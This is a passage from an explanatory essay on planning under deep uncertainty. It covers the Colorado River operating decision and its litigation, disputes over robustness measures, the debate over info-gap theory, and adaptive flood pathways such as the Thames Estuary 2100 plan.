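The bureau used a simplified form of PRIM to look for the conditions in which each alternative failed. It described each trace by statistics such as the driest single year or the average flow in the driest ten years, and looked for a cut-off on one statistic at a time. This loses some accuracy but makes the results easy to understand. Under the Supply Driven alternative, for example, Lake Powell is likely to fall below 3,500 feet if flow in the driest ten years averages less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. Flow averaged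 11.8 million in the worst ten-year drought on record, from 2012 to 2021.

People can compare those two numbers without accepting any forecast. If the river has another decade like the recent one, the Supply Driven rules will probably not protect the dam. The cut-off is approximate, though, because the bureau set it so that about 90 percent of the futures on the wetter side met the goal. Some wetter futures therefore miss the goal, and some drier ones may meet it.

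### From 1,200 futures to a decision

The draft named no preferred alternative because the bureau still hoped that the seven states would agree on one, but they did not. *The Colorado River Basin Is Running Out of Water* (Gardner, 2026) reported that the 2025–2026 winter snowpack was the lowest on record and that both reservoirs reached record lows in August.

The final impact statement, released on July 31, added a sixth alternative and named it the preferred one. The government adopted it on August 21. It sets up a framework for 2027 to 2036 within which the Secretary of the Interior will issue new operating rules, usually every two years, instead of fixing them for decades. The framework limits releases from Lake Powell to between 5.0 and 12.0 million acre-feet a year. It also caps cuts to the Lower Basin states at 3.0 million acre-feet a year, which is 40 percent of the 7.5 million they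 receive in a normal year.

The first set of rules is much narrower. Under the Bureau of Reclamation's *Future Colorado River Operations* (2026), the Lower Basin loses 1.25 million acre-feet in each of 2027 and 2028, the amount its states had proposed. Releases from Lake Powell will normally be between 6 and 8.23 million acre-feet, but can drop to 5 million after consultation.

The Secretary keeps a great deal of discretion. If the states and other parties agree on a recommendation, the department will give it priority, and if they do not, the Secretary decides. The Secretary can also take temporary measures outside the two-year rules in an emergency and can replace the whole framework before 2036. But the department must consult the states and tribes, share out cuts according to existing law unless the holders of water rights agree otherwise, and do a further environmental review if it goes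 outside the ranges it has analyzed. The Bureau of Reclamation notes that no court or legislature has tested the full extent of the government's own authority over the river, mainly because past operations rested on agreements.

This discretion also weakens the link between the simulations and the decision. Analysts cannot simulate a range, so for the final statement they wrote and tested one set of example rules that fell inside it. The Department of the Interior says the example does not bind it. The government may never adopt the tested rules, so the results cannot show how well the river would do under whatever a future Secretary chooses in 2031.

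The states' reactions split by basin. Utah was "encouraged", while Arizona called the plan "draconian" (Cohen and Fernandez, 2026). The plan imposes no cuts on the Upper Basin, whose states argue that poor snowfall already leaves their users short and that releases should follow the river's actual supply. The Lower Basin states wanted mandatory cuts everywhere. California's river commissioner, JB Hamby, called the decision "a bridge, not a permanent solution" and said that three states could not carry the responsibility of seven, Eos reported.

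Nevada sued on August 24. The WRRC's *Nevada Sues Over New Colorado River Plan’s ‘Devasting’ Cuts* (2026) puts the state's loss in the first two years at 50,000 acre-feet a year, or 17 percent of its share. But in its announcement, *Nevada Files Lawsuit Against Department of the Interior over Colorado River Operations* (Galang, 2026), the state warns of a loss of more than 70 percent. According to Inside Climate News' *Fearing ‘Catastrophic Impacts’ From Water Cuts, Nevada Sues Feds Over Colorado River*, Nevada says its 300,000 acre-feet could shrink to as little as 86,500 under the ten-year plan. The department replies, in effect, that it has adopted only a maximum and has not yet decided who would bear cuts of that size. The wide range gives the Secretary room to adapt, but it also means Nevada cannot plan on more than a fraction of its water.

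Arizona asked to join the case in October and said the cuts would devastate its economy (Casanova 2026, *Arizona Joins Nevada’s Lawsuit Challenging Federal Colorado River Plan*). In early November the federal government asked for more time to respond (Klepp 2026, *Federal government seeks more time to respond to Arizona's Colorado River lawsuit*).

RAND's researchers hope that people who cannot agree on assumptions can still agree on a decision. On the Colorado River, years of shared modeling, training sessions and public tools did not produce an agreed decision. The states may well have come to understand the river better, but they were arguing mostly about who should give up water, which simulations of the flow cannot settle.

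### When measures of robustness disagree

The share of futures in which a plan meets a goal is one of many measures of robustness. Others include the plan's worst result, its average result, its largest regret, and the share of futures in which its regret stays below some limit. No measure is best for every purpose, and the choice of measure can change which plan ranks first.

Even a single measure can give different answers. The town's original cost table had three futures, in which the low wall cost $4, $12 and $30 million, the high wall $12 million each time, and the raisable wall $6, $10 and $15 million. The best wall by share of futures depends on where the town sets its limit:

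| Limit on total cost | Low wall | High wall | Raisable wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| $10 million | 1 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| $12 million | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

Each wall is the best choice in one of the three futures. If the town instead requires regret of no more than $3 million, the raisable wall meets that limit in all three futures, and the others meet it in two.

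In *Is robustness really robust?*, Matteo Giuliani and Andrea Castelletti (2016) found the same problem in a real system, Lake Como in northern Italy, where dam operators must balance flood protection against water for irrigation. Different definitions of robustness led to different choices about how to run the dam.

McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness Metrics*, explain why different measures of robustness can rank the same plans differently. Each measure depends on three choices. Analysts choose whether to use the results themselves, regrets, or a simple pass or fail. They choose whether to count all futures, only the worst, or some group in between. Then they choose how to combine the numbers, such as by averaging them or measuring how much they vary. Measures based on similar choices will usually rank plans alike. Measures that differ widely, such as the worst result and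 the average, are more likely to produce different rankings, especially when one plan does better in good futures and another in bad ones. Case studies of water supply in Adelaide, a regulated lake in Italy and flood protection on a river modeled on the Rhine confirmed this pattern.

Planners have to choose a measure that fits what they care about. The Bureau of Reclamation chose pass or fail because experts on each resource could set their own standard, and because PRIM only works on futures sorted into successes and failures. A pass-or-fail test is reasonable for a dam with a dangerous water level, but harder to defend for a cost limit that somebody picked because it was a round number. Running several measures side by side takes little extra work and shows whether the choice matters. If one plan does well on all of them, it doesn't, and if no plan does, people at least know what they are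 disagreeing about.

### Does counting futures bring back probabilities?

The Bureau of Reclamation says that the percentage of futures in which a plan meets its goal serves only to rank the plan against the alternatives. It does not read a score of 60 percent as a 60 percent chance of success, because its futures cover a much wider range of conditions than a risk analysis would.

But this is the same arithmetic as calculating a probability when every future is equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad use this to challenge the whole approach. The advice to prefer plans that do well in many futures may sound sensible only because people assume that many futures are more probable than a few. If so, the method relies on the probabilities that deep uncertainty was supposed to rule out.

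Even if the scores are used only to rank plans, the ranking depends on the mix of futures, which somebody has to choose. Suppose one set of river rules meets its goal in every wet future and 40 percent of dry ones, and another meets it in 80 percent of wet futures and 70 percent of dry ones. If half the futures are dry, the scores are 70 and 75 percent, and the second set ranks higher. If only a quarter are dry, the scores are 85 and 77.5 percent, and the first set ranks higher.

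Analysts chose the set of futures for the Colorado carefully, but it still reflects their judgment. The largest of their five sources had 5,600 traces, and they removed 996 very wet ones because they found the high flows dubious and did not want to make the whole set wetter. They picked 200 of their 400 traces, including the 150 from that source, with a procedure that favors traces least like those already selected. The Bureau of Reclamation reports that about half of the final 400 are drier than the average for 1988–2024. In at least half, the driest ten years are drier than any ten years since 1906. So even before anyone ran the model, the Supply Driven rules were likely to fail the 3,500-foot goal in at least half the futures. Excluding a flow because it is dubious is also hard to distinguish from giving it a probability of zero.

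This problem affects the cut-off of 11.9 million acre-feet less than it affects the scores. Adding a few hundred wet traces would raise the alternative's score without making a ten-year drought any easier to survive. The cut-off would still move a little, because the bureau's 90 percent standard is also based on a count of futures.

Analysts can rely less on counting the futures in which each plan succeeds. Sometimes one plan succeeds in every future where another does, and in others as well. It then scores at least as high however people weight the futures, so nobody has to defend the mix of futures tested. Analysts can also report, as the town did, how probable the failure conditions would have to be before another plan became the better choice. This makes the role of probability explicit and lets each person supply their own estimate. Some hidden weighting remains, because the town's average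 costs inside and outside the box still counted each simulated future equally.

Mogensen and Thorstad look for a different kind of justification in voting theory. In approval voting, each voter may approve any number of candidates, and the candidate with the most approvals wins. If futures are the voters and plans are the candidates, a future counts as approving every plan that meets the goal in it, and the most robust plan is the one with the most approvals. An election gives every citizen an equal vote without assuming that all citizens are equally likely to be right. Similarly, counting each future once might be a way of treating futures equally without assuming that all futures are equally likely.

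The analogy between futures and voters works best when the futures represent people's views. If seven states each believe a different forecast, giving each forecast one vote is a recognizable form of fairness. The analogy works less well for 1,200 computer runs, because a streamflow trace has no claim to an equal vote as a citizen does. An analyst can also create more voters by splitting one future into three, the same double counting that affects the rule of weighting all futures equally. Voting theory does not specify who should get a vote, and in robust decision making much depends on which futures get one.

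### Why settle for "good enough"?

Mogensen and Thorstad's other challenge is to satisficing. A planner who cares about robustness could still look for the best available result, for example by minimizing the average regret across futures. It is not clear why a planner should instead set a limit and ignore how far above or below it each result falls. With a limit of $12 million, the high wall passes in all three of the town's futures, so the town would prefer it to the raisable wall, which costs half as much if the sea rises a little but exceeds the limit in one future. The raisable wall exceeds it by only $3 million, but an excess of $300 million would count the same.

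Planners who count passes don't have to put every outcome on one scale. Approval voting has the same advantage. Voters mark only yes or no for each candidate, so nobody has to say how much better one candidate is than another or compare one voter's enthusiasm with another's. Similarly, the river's managers can say whether a fish population survives and whether a city receives its water without deciding how many fish are worth an acre-foot of water. To average these outcomes, they would need such an exchange rate, and the people involved are unlikely to agree on one.

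The test also has the advantage that, if the goal is absolute, adding a new plan doesn't change the futures in which the old plans succeed. Nobody can therefore change how the old plans compare by proposing a marina, as they could under minimax regret. This advantage disappears if planners define success by regret.

Some limits also mark a point where the consequences change sharply. Glen Canyon Dam can generate power with the water at 3,491 feet but not at 3,489, so that two-foot drop matters far more than a drop from 3,591 to 3,589. Satisficing is easy to justify in such cases. When results worsen gradually, a single limit discards information, and analysts would do better to try several limits or report how badly a plan fails as well as how often.

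Mogensen and Thorstad offer these as motivations for robust satisficing and use them to decide which version of the rule is most defensible, but they do not show that it beats every rival. A planner who can compare outcomes on a common scale, and whose loss grows steadily, has little reason to prefer robust satisficing to a rule based on the size of the loss.

### Structuring a decision without making it

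Casey Helgeson, a philosopher who works on climate decisions, thinks people who argue about the right rule miss much of the method's value. Decision theorists usually start with a finished table of options, futures and outcomes, and ask which option to choose. In *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (2020), Helgeson notes that methods for deep uncertainty focus far more on building the table. On this view, robust decision making helps people work out which options to consider, which uncertainties matter and which outcomes to measure, and leaves the choice to them.

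RAND's own descriptions are largely consistent with this. Lempert and colleagues use the computer to help people deliberate, not to give them a ranking to follow. They also treat the choice of a robustness measure as part of framing the problem, so people can revise it along with the rest of the framing.

The town's most useful discovery was that the raisable wall fails when the warning is short, which prompted the addition of the gauges and the standing contract. None of the rules for choosing among three walls would have led to this fourth option. Members of the public who tested their own strategies for the Colorado similarly helped to design one of the alternatives.

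Helgeson's view answers part of the philosophical challenge, because searching for weak points does not require a theory of rational choice. Somebody must still choose, however, and the structure of the analysis can influence the choice. A council that sees only the share of futures in which each wall stays under $12 million will lean toward the high wall, while one that sees regrets will lean toward the raisable one. On the Colorado, the Department of the Interior justified its framework as "a practical approach to robust protection of critical infrastructure" that also took account of harm to water users, rather than simply adopting the alternative with the highest score. The department had to judge how much harm to users was acceptable for a given amount of protection, and Nevada and Arizona are now asking a court to review that judgment.

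## What does info-gap theory add, and can it handle severe uncertainty?

The scores in robust decision making depend on which futures analysts choose to simulate, but info-gap decision theory doesn't require a list of futures. Planners start with their best estimate and ask how wrong it could be before the result becomes unacceptable. Yakov Ben-Haim, an engineer at the Technion in Israel, developed the theory for situations in which people know neither the probabilities nor how bad the worst case could be. "Info-gap" is his term for the difference between what people know and what they need to know to make a responsible decision.

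People use info-gap theory in engineering, economics, medicine and conservation. Moshe Sniedovich, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, has persistently argued that it restates an old rule and cannot handle severe uncertainty.

### Robustness and opportuneness

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Info-Gap Decision Theory (IG)*, gives the analysis three components:

- a model of the system, with a best estimate of whatever is uncertain
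- a family of sets of possibilities, which begins with the estimate alone and widens around it
- a minimum acceptable result

Suppose the coastal town wants to put a turbine in its tidal channel and has two designs. Its engineers estimate the speed of the current at 3 meters per second. At that speed, design 1 would earn $100,000 a year and design 2 would earn $80,000. For every 0.1 meters per second slower the current is, design 1 earns $10,000 less a year and design 2 earns $5,000 less. If the current is faster, their earnings rise at the same rates. The engineers measured the current for only a few days, and nobody knows how far off the estimate is.

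Let h be the size of the error, counted in steps of 0.1 meters per second. The set U(h) contains every speed within h steps of the estimate, so U(0) contains only 3.0 and U(2) runs from 2.8 to 3.2. Write R(d, v) for the income of design d at speed v, and r for the minimum acceptable income. Robustness is the widest error at which the income is still sure to be acceptable:

robustness(d, r) = the largest h for which the minimum of R(d, v) over all v in U(h) is at least r

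The lowest income in U(h), in thousands of dollars, is 100 − 10h for design 1 and 80 − 5h for design 2. Robustness is therefore (100 − r)/10 for design 1 and (80 − r)/5 for design 2, or zero where these are negative.

| Minimum income | Robustness of design 1 | Robustness of design 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | 0 | 0 |
| $80,000 | 2 | 0 |
| $70,000 | 3 | 2 |
| $60,000 | 4 | 4 |
| $40,000 | 6 | 8 |

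If the town needs $70,000 a year to repay a loan, design 1 is more robust, because it can tolerate a current 0.3 meters per second slower than estimated, while design 2 can tolerate only 0.2. If $40,000 is enough, design 2 is more robust. The two robustness curves cross at $60,000.

Each design has zero robustness at its own predicted income, because the slightest shortfall in the current would bring income below the prediction. Ben-Haim concludes that planners should not rank options by their predicted results when the predictions may be badly wrong. Planners can gain robustness only by accepting a lower minimum income. The slope of the curve gives this trade-off, which is $10,000 of guaranteed income per step of robustness with design 1 and $5,000 with design 2.

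As the aim becomes more ambitious, the more robust choice shifts from the design that is less sensitive to error to the one with the better forecast. Robustness in this sense therefore differs from caution. A town with a large loan to repay has a reason to choose the more sensitive turbine, because the steadier one would leave it almost no margin.

Errors can also work in the town's favor. Ben-Haim calls an option opportune if a small favorable error is enough to make a windfall possible. For a windfall of w, the measure is:

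opportuneness(d, w) = the smallest h for which the maximum of R(d, v) over all v in U(h) is at least w

Low values are better here. If $120,000 would pay for a new pier, design 1 could earn it with a current 0.2 meters per second faster than estimated, while design 2 would need one 0.8 meters per second faster. So when $40,000 is enough, the town has to weigh design 2's greater robustness against design 1's better chance of a windfall. The two aims do not always conflict, since a subsidy of $10,000 a year would improve both measures for either design. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed*, Ben-Haim (2012) suggests using opportuneness to break ties between equally robust options, or giving up a little robustness where doing so greatly improves the chance of a windfall.

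When nobody can write down a formula, Ben-Haim uses five qualities as stand-ins for robustness: resilience, redundancy, flexibility, adaptiveness and comprehensiveness. They do not always help, as his example of nuclear weapons shows. Redundant safety devices make an accidental explosion less likely, but any of them may stick and stop the weapon from working in a war.

He also compares two imaginary systems for supervising the weapons. The existing one relies mainly on human observation and decision, and the new one uses automation and artificial intelligence to assess threats. The new system should work better, but people know less about how it would behave. The existing system is probably the more robust choice if it comfortably meets the requirements for safety and reliability, but the new one may be more robust if the existing one barely meets them.

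Info-gap planners accept a good enough result but maximize robustness, their margin for error. The formula doesn't specify how wide that margin should be, so Ben-Haim leaves that to the planner's judgment. A planner with a modest goal may therefore still want more money or authority to widen the margin, which is one way preparing for everything could lead to seeking power.

### Is it the worst-case rule in another form?

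In his 2006 book, Ben-Haim called info-gap "radically different from all current theories of decision under uncertainty". *The Art and Science of Modeling Decision-Making Under Severe Uncertainty* (Sniedovich, 2007) proved that info-gap is a special case of maximin, Wald's worst-case rule.

His proof makes the size of the error part of the planner's choice. The planner chooses a design and a number h, and the design is then tested at the worst speed in U(h). The score is h if the design still earns the required minimum at that speed, and zero otherwise. Suppose the minimum is $70,000 and the planner chooses design 1. With h = 3, the worst speed reduces the income only to $70,000, so the score is 3. With h = 4, it reduces the income to $60,000, so the score is 0. The best score the planner can guarantee is 3 with design 1 and 2 with design 2. These are the designs' robustness values, so a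 planner who applies the worst-case rule to these scores makes the info-gap choice.

In an FAQ on the theory, Ben-Haim (2010) replies that the two rules can recommend different options. Suppose the town believes the current could be up to 0.6 meters per second slower than estimated. The lowest income is then $40,000 with design 1 and $50,000 with design 2, so the worst-case rule favors design 2. But if the town needs $70,000, info-gap favors design 1 because it earns that much at more speeds, though neither design guarantees it over the whole range. If the town has no idea how large the error could be, it cannot apply the worst-case rule to income, though it still knows what it owes on the loan.

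Both calculations are correct. Sniedovich applies maximin to the size of the error a design can tolerate, while Ben-Haim applies it to income. Ben-Haim accepts that an outside observer can always describe an info-gap choice as a maximin choice, by supposing that the planner believes the error has a suitable limit. He also accepts that methods for computing maximin solutions will often compute robustness. These two concessions leave little support for the claim that info-gap theory is radically different from maximin.

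Planners using the worst-case rule have to set a limit on how bad the world could be, whereas those using info-gap have to set a limit on how bad a result people can accept. The town knows its loan payments far better than it knows the slowest possible current, so it can set the info-gap limit more easily.

### A search around a poor estimate

Sniedovich's other objection is more damaging. Ben-Haim recommends info-gap for cases in which the best estimate may be badly wrong, yet the analysis starts from that estimate and considers larger errors only until the option first fails. Sniedovich proved that an option's robustness does not depend on the size of the full range of possibilities, as long as that range extends a little beyond the point of failure. Design 1 has a robustness of 3 whether the current could be up to 0.4 or up to 2 meters per second slower than estimated.

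Sniedovich (2010), in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory*, equates info-gap's robustness measure with the "radius of stability", an established measure of how far conditions can move from a given point before a system stops meeting its requirements. He does not object to worst-case analysis itself, and recommends methods that apply it to the whole range of possibilities or a fair sample of it.

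He illustrates the problem with an investor who divides a budget between two securities and needs a final value of at least 10. The investor's best estimate is that the whole budget would grow to 16 in the first security or 14 in the second. If the uncertainty sets are widening circles centered on this pair of estimates, the most robust plan puts three fifths of the money into the first security. The investor then reaches 10 as long as the true pair of values is within about 7.2 of the estimates, and this distance is the plan's robustness. If the estimates were 20 and 20, the most robust plan would be an even split, with a robustness of about 14.1.

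The difference between three fifths and a half may matter little to an investor, but when Sniedovich moves the estimates step by step from 10 and 20 to 20 and 10, the share in the first security rises from nothing to the whole budget. An investor whose estimates are little better than guesses has no good reason to trust any of these plans. Sniedovich presents this as a dilemma. If the estimate is good enough to build on, the uncertainty is not severe, and if the uncertainty is severe, the analysis should not focus on values near the estimate.

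Ben-Haim answers that the sets usually have no outer limit, so the analysis is not confined to a small region. They stop widening only at physical or logical limits, such as the fact that mass cannot be negative. He adds that the method does not assume the estimate is right, since it measures how much error in the estimate a decision can tolerate. The greater the robustness, the further from the estimate people can be confident in the decision.

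Having no outer limit does not answer the objection, because the calculation still stops at the first failure. A hypothetical third turbine earns $75,000 at any speed above 1 meter per second, except between 2.85 and 2.9, where vibration forces it to shut down. With a minimum of $70,000, its robustness is only 1, so info-gap ranks it below both other designs. Yet at 2.5, 2 or 1.5 meters per second, it is the only one of the three that repays the loan. Analysts using robust decision making would probably notice this, because they would also simulate those slower currents.

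Ben-Haim's point about large robustness is better, but it depends on knowing what counts as large. A margin of 0.3 meters per second is large if the engineers have measured the current for a year, but not if someone guessed it from a passing boat. The town therefore needs some idea of how big the error is likely to be, and info-gap theory is meant for people who don't have one.

The objection is weaker when planners repeat the analysis from several very different estimates, as Sniedovich advises. If one option ranks first from every estimate, its ranking does not depend on any single one. The investor's plans would fail this test, while the turbines would pass it whenever at least one of them meets the minimum at the estimated speed.

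### When does more robustness mean a better chance?

Ben-Haim's most ambitious defense is a set of results he calls proxy theorems. *When is Non-Probabilistic Robustness a Good Probabilistic Bet?* (Ben-Haim 2011) gives conditions under which the more robust of two options is also more likely to succeed, where success means meeting the minimum. When those conditions hold, planners could choose the option more likely to succeed without knowing any probabilities.

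The turbines show why this can work. Design 1 earns $70,000 at any speed of at least 2.7 meters per second, and design 2 at any speed of at least 2.8. Any speed high enough for design 2 is also high enough for design 1, so design 1 is at least as likely to succeed, whatever the probabilities of different wind speeds. The argument doesn't use the estimate of 3 meters per second. But the town could have reached the same conclusion by comparing 2.7 with 2.8, without drawing any sets.

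Ben-Haim's main theorem covers harder cases. It applies when the result depends on a single uncertain number and either always rises or always falls as that number increases, as the turbines' income does. Given some technical conditions on the sets, robustness and the probability of success then rank two options alike if and only if the sets are "coherent" with the true probabilities. Ben-Haim describes coherence as a kind of overlap in the information that the sets and the probabilities contain. It holds automatically when neither depends on which option people choose.

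When a decision involves several uncertain quantities, Ben-Haim sometimes combines them into one number, such as an investor's total return on many assets. The range of that number then depends on how the investor divides the money, so coherence is no longer automatic.

Info-gap can favor the worse bet when two designs face different kinds of uncertainty, as a change to the turbine example shows. Suppose design 2 does not depend on the speed of the current, but silt clogs it, and it loses $5,000 for every week of cleaning beyond the expected number. It can tolerate two extra weeks and still earn $70,000, while design 1 can still tolerate three steps of slower current. Info-gap therefore favors design 1, by 3 to 2. But if there is a 30 percent chance that the current is too slow for design 1 and a 10 percent chance that design 2 needs more than two extra weeks, design 2 is the better bet,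 with a 90 percent chance of earning $70,000 compared with 70 percent for design 1. The ranking also depends on the units. If the town merely counted cleaning time in half-weeks, design 2's robustness would rise from 2 to 4 and the ranking would reverse.

Ben-Haim accepts that more robustness need not mean a higher probability of success, and cites work by Davidovitch showing that proofs of the link need very strict conditions. He also accepts that the highest available probability of success may still be very small. Planners do not know the probabilities, so it is unclear how they could know that their sets are coherent with them. Ben-Haim answers that competition favors agents whose sets happen to be coherent, even if the agents are unaware of it. The journal version, *Robust satisficing and the probability of survival* (Ben-Haim, 2014), applies the theorems to foraging animals and finance.

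This answer fits foraging quite well, because animals face similar choices many times and those that bet badly tend to starve. The town will build only one turbine, so it cannot rely on selection among towns to correct its uncertainty sets. The theorems show that info-gap can be a good bet, but a planner facing an unfamiliar problem cannot use them to check whether it is one.

### What ecologists and engineers found

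The dispute mattered in ecology, where researchers were using info-gap to plan the protection of endangered species. In a 2006 paper, Atte Moilanen, Mark Burgman and others recommended it as "a standard practice" for designing nature reserves with computers. Burgman later defended it on narrower grounds. He argued that managers eventually have to buy the land or build the fence, and then want to know how far off their estimate could be before the plan failed. Sniedovich (2008), in *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making*, replied that ecologists were using it to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty, as its supporters had promoted it, and not to check decisions they had already made.

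Hayes, Barry and colleagues, who had not taken part in the dispute, reviewed this work in *Severe uncertainty and info-gap decision theory* (2013). They raised four concerns: the results are sensitive to the initial estimate, the analysis is local, the way analysts measure error is arbitrary, and the method relies on ideas of plausibility without a proper basis. For example, the choice between measuring cleaning time in weeks or half-weeks is arbitrary, and deciding whether a margin of 0.3 meters per second is large relies on ideas of plausibility.

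The review also found that ecologists applied info-gap almost entirely to uncertain numbers inside a model. They usually ignored the possibility that the model was wrong or that those numbers were related, though both can matter just as much. This criticism applies more to the users than to the theory, since Ben-Haim allows sets of whole functions as well as sets of numbers. Hayes and his colleagues advised ecologists not to treat info-gap as the default for severe uncertainty and to explain in each case why they expected it to help, which still allows the kind of check Burgman described.

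Engineers still use and modify the method. In *Robust Operation of Distribution Networks*, Xiong, Boskos and colleagues (2026) planned a day's electricity supply for a simulated network with 33 connection points, solar panels, batteries and four generators. They set a budget of about $260,000, 25 percent above the lowest cost if every forecast proved right, and looked for the plan that could tolerate the largest errors in the demand and sunshine forecasts without going over budget.

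The standard info-gap sets widened in proportion to each forecast, and the best plan could tolerate errors of about 18 percent. But the 11 o'clock forecast for one group of solar panels was zero, and 18 percent of zero is still zero, so the analysis treated their output as certain, although they had produced some power at that hour on more than half of the days on record. Xiong and colleagues designed a variant that uses about a year of records to set a separate range for each hour. They then tested the plans from both versions, and one from a conventional probability-based method, on the same 100 new scenarios.

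| Method | Cost of initial plan | Average cost of later adjustments | Average total | Penalty actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard info-gap | $218,217 | $26,564 | $244,781 | 12 |
| Probability-based planning | $213,380 | $20,690 | $234,069 | 6 |
| Info-gap with ranges from data | $223,117 | $10,735 | $233,852 | 0 |

Standard info-gap used the most penalty actions (emergency steps such as cutting off customers or wasting solar power) and had the highest total cost. The variant used none, but its total cost was only about $200 lower than that of probability-based planning, which had drawn its scenarios from the ranges the variant found.

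The test used a year of hourly records, so the uncertainty was not severe, and Ben-Haim himself says that people with reliable probabilities do not need info-gap. The result is a good reason to use data where they exist. The trouble at 11 o'clock is a more general warning, because it came from the shape of the sets, which planners without data must also choose. They could avoid it by adding a fixed margin to every forecast, but they would have to decide how large to make the margin.

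## How do adaptive plans decide when to change course?

Robust decision making and info-gap theory mostly test plans that stay fixed after adoption. Planners can also design a plan to change. *Adapt or Perish* (Walker, Haasnoot and Kwakkel, 2013), a review of planning methods, calls this "dynamic robustness". The coastal town's raisable wall is a simple example, but the town needs to know what to watch and to start work before the water gets too high.

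The best-known method for planning such changes is dynamic adaptive policy pathways, which the Dutch researcher Marjolijn Haasnoot and three colleagues published in 2013. Schlumberger, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *A review of tools and resources to support Decision-Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, describe the resulting plan as a strategy with initial actions, long-term options and signals for adaptation. Flood planners in London and the Netherlands had already used earlier versions of the method, and their plans are among the few adaptive plans old enough to have gone through a full revision.

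### Tipping points and triggers

Planners start with a goal, such as keeping the town's chance of a flood below 1 percent in any year. For each measure, they work out how far the sea could rise before the measure no longer met that goal. They call this the measure's adaptation tipping point. A wall past its tipping point still stops most storms, but not as many as the town requires. If the town accepted a 2 percent chance, it could rely on the same wall for longer.

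The planners then list what could follow each measure:

| Measure | Meets the goal until the sea has risen by | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| Low wall, ordinary foundations | 40 cm | Demolish it and build a high wall, or move inland |
| Low wall, wide foundations | 40 cm | Raise it, or move inland |
| High or raised wall | 100 cm | Move inland |
| Moving inland | No limit in the range studied | Nothing needed |

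Planners usually draw these sequences of measures like a subway map. Each measure is a line that ends at its tipping point, and stations show where the town can change to another measure. A pathway is one route across the map. The two low walls protect the town equally well and fail at the same point, but the one on wide foundations leaves an extra route open, so it is the better first step if the foundations are cheap enough.

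The last step is to choose signposts, such as the sea level at the town's tide gauge, and a trigger for each. A trigger is the reading at which the town starts work on the next measure. It has to come before the tipping point, because construction takes time:

trigger level = tipping point − (rate of rise × lead time)

If the town needs ten years to get permission, find the money and raise the wall, the trigger depends on how fast the sea is rising:

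| Rate of rise | Sea reaches 40 cm after | Trigger level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mm a year | 80 years | 35 cm |
| 10 mm a year | 40 years | 30 cm |
| 20 mm a year | 20 years | 20 cm |

A trigger of 20 centimeters is early enough in all three cases, but if the sea rises by only 5 millimeters a year, the town will finish the work 30 years before it needs to. With a trigger of 35 centimeters and a rise of 20 millimeters a year, the wall will be too low for seven and a half years.

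The town therefore still needs to forecast how fast the sea will rise over the next ten years, which is easier than forecasting how high it will be in a century. A measure that takes 30 years to build needs a 30-year forecast, so the method helps least with the largest projects.

Planners also use a forecast to choose the first route. *Lessons learned from applying adaptation pathways in flood risk management* (Bloemen, Reeder and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual process for flood planning, in which planners compare the costs and benefits of each route under the most likely rate of change and recommend the best one. They then monitor the variables that would show whether to switch, speed up or slow down. Bloemen and colleagues accept that an early step may still prove to be a mistake, and say only that keeping other routes open reduces the risk.

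### Pathways on an invented river

Haasnoot, Middelkoop and colleagues (2012) tested the approach on the Waas, an imaginary river modeled on a stretch of the Waal, a branch of the Rhine. The Waas flows between embankments past a city, villages, farms and nature reserves. Planners can raise the embankments, give the river more room to spread, persuade upstream countries to hold back water, or adapt buildings so that floods do less damage.

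Planning studies at the time usually compared the present with one or two target years. The Waas model instead simulates the river year by year, so the same climate trend can produce many different sequences of wet and dry years. It also includes people's reactions, such as how a flood changes what the public demands and what the authorities build.

To make a map, planners run one measure through all the sequences and record the year it reaches its tipping point. They might find that slightly higher embankments last until some time between 2040 and 2075, and a wider river until some time between 2060 and 2100. They then add a second measure at each of those points and run the model again. Some orders of measures are wasteful. For example, a town that builds houses beside the river can widen the river later only by demolishing them.

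In this case study, natural variability affected decisions more than climate change did. If a large flood comes early, people want higher embankments early, whatever the long-term trend. Triggers can therefore mislead planners, because a run of bad years can look like climate change and a run of good years can hide it.

### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London has faced the same problem on the Thames. After a disastrous flood in 1953, Britain built the Thames Barrier, a row of steel gates across the river at Woolwich, in operation since 1982. The Environment Agency, which manages flood defenses in England, began the Thames Estuary 2100 project in 2002 and published its plan in 2012. The defenses protect 1.42 million people and homes worth £321 billion.

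The Thames Barrier could fail because a storm tide is too high for it, or because the Environment Agency has to close it so often that engineers have no time to maintain it. The walls upstream in London are only high enough for ordinary high tides, so the barrier has to close more often as the sea rises. The agency's limit is an average of 50 closures a year. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more tides.

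The thresholds, which London Climate Change Partnership's *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) lists, are therefore of two kinds. Some are water levels with a 1-in-1,000 chance of occurring in any year, measured from the zero point of British maps. The others are numbers of closures. The agency has to finish each step before the estuary reaches the threshold:

| Step | Threshold | Deadline in the original plan | Deadline since 2023 |
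|---|---|---|---|
| Raise downstream walls by 0.3 or 0.6 m | 1-in-1,000 level above 5.24 m at Southend | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise upstream walls by 0.5 m | 50 closures a year | 2065 | 2050 |
| Upgrade or replace the barrier, and raise downstream walls by another 1–1.5 m | 1-in-1,000 level above 6.5 m at the barrier | 2070 | 2070 |
| Raise upstream walls by another 0.5 m | 50 closures a year | 2100 | 2090 |

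The original plan had four options for the barrier. The agency could improve the existing one, combine it with marshes that store flood water, build a new one downstream, or build one with locks for ships. The barrier with locks could close on many ordinary tides as well as in storms. Every option began with the same maintenance and the same higher walls downstream, so the agency could start work without choosing among them.

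The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* now lists seven options, partly because it counts different sites separately. The agency finds that the balance of costs and benefits is very similar for four of them: the upgrade, the upgrade with flood storage, and a new single-gated barrier at either of two sites. Barriers with locks cost too much to justify on current projections, but the agency expects London to need a barrier with locks by 2120 whatever it chooses now. It could add locks and a second set of gates to any of the barriers it is considering, so the next choice will affect where the locks go but will not rule them out.

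### What the ten-year review changed

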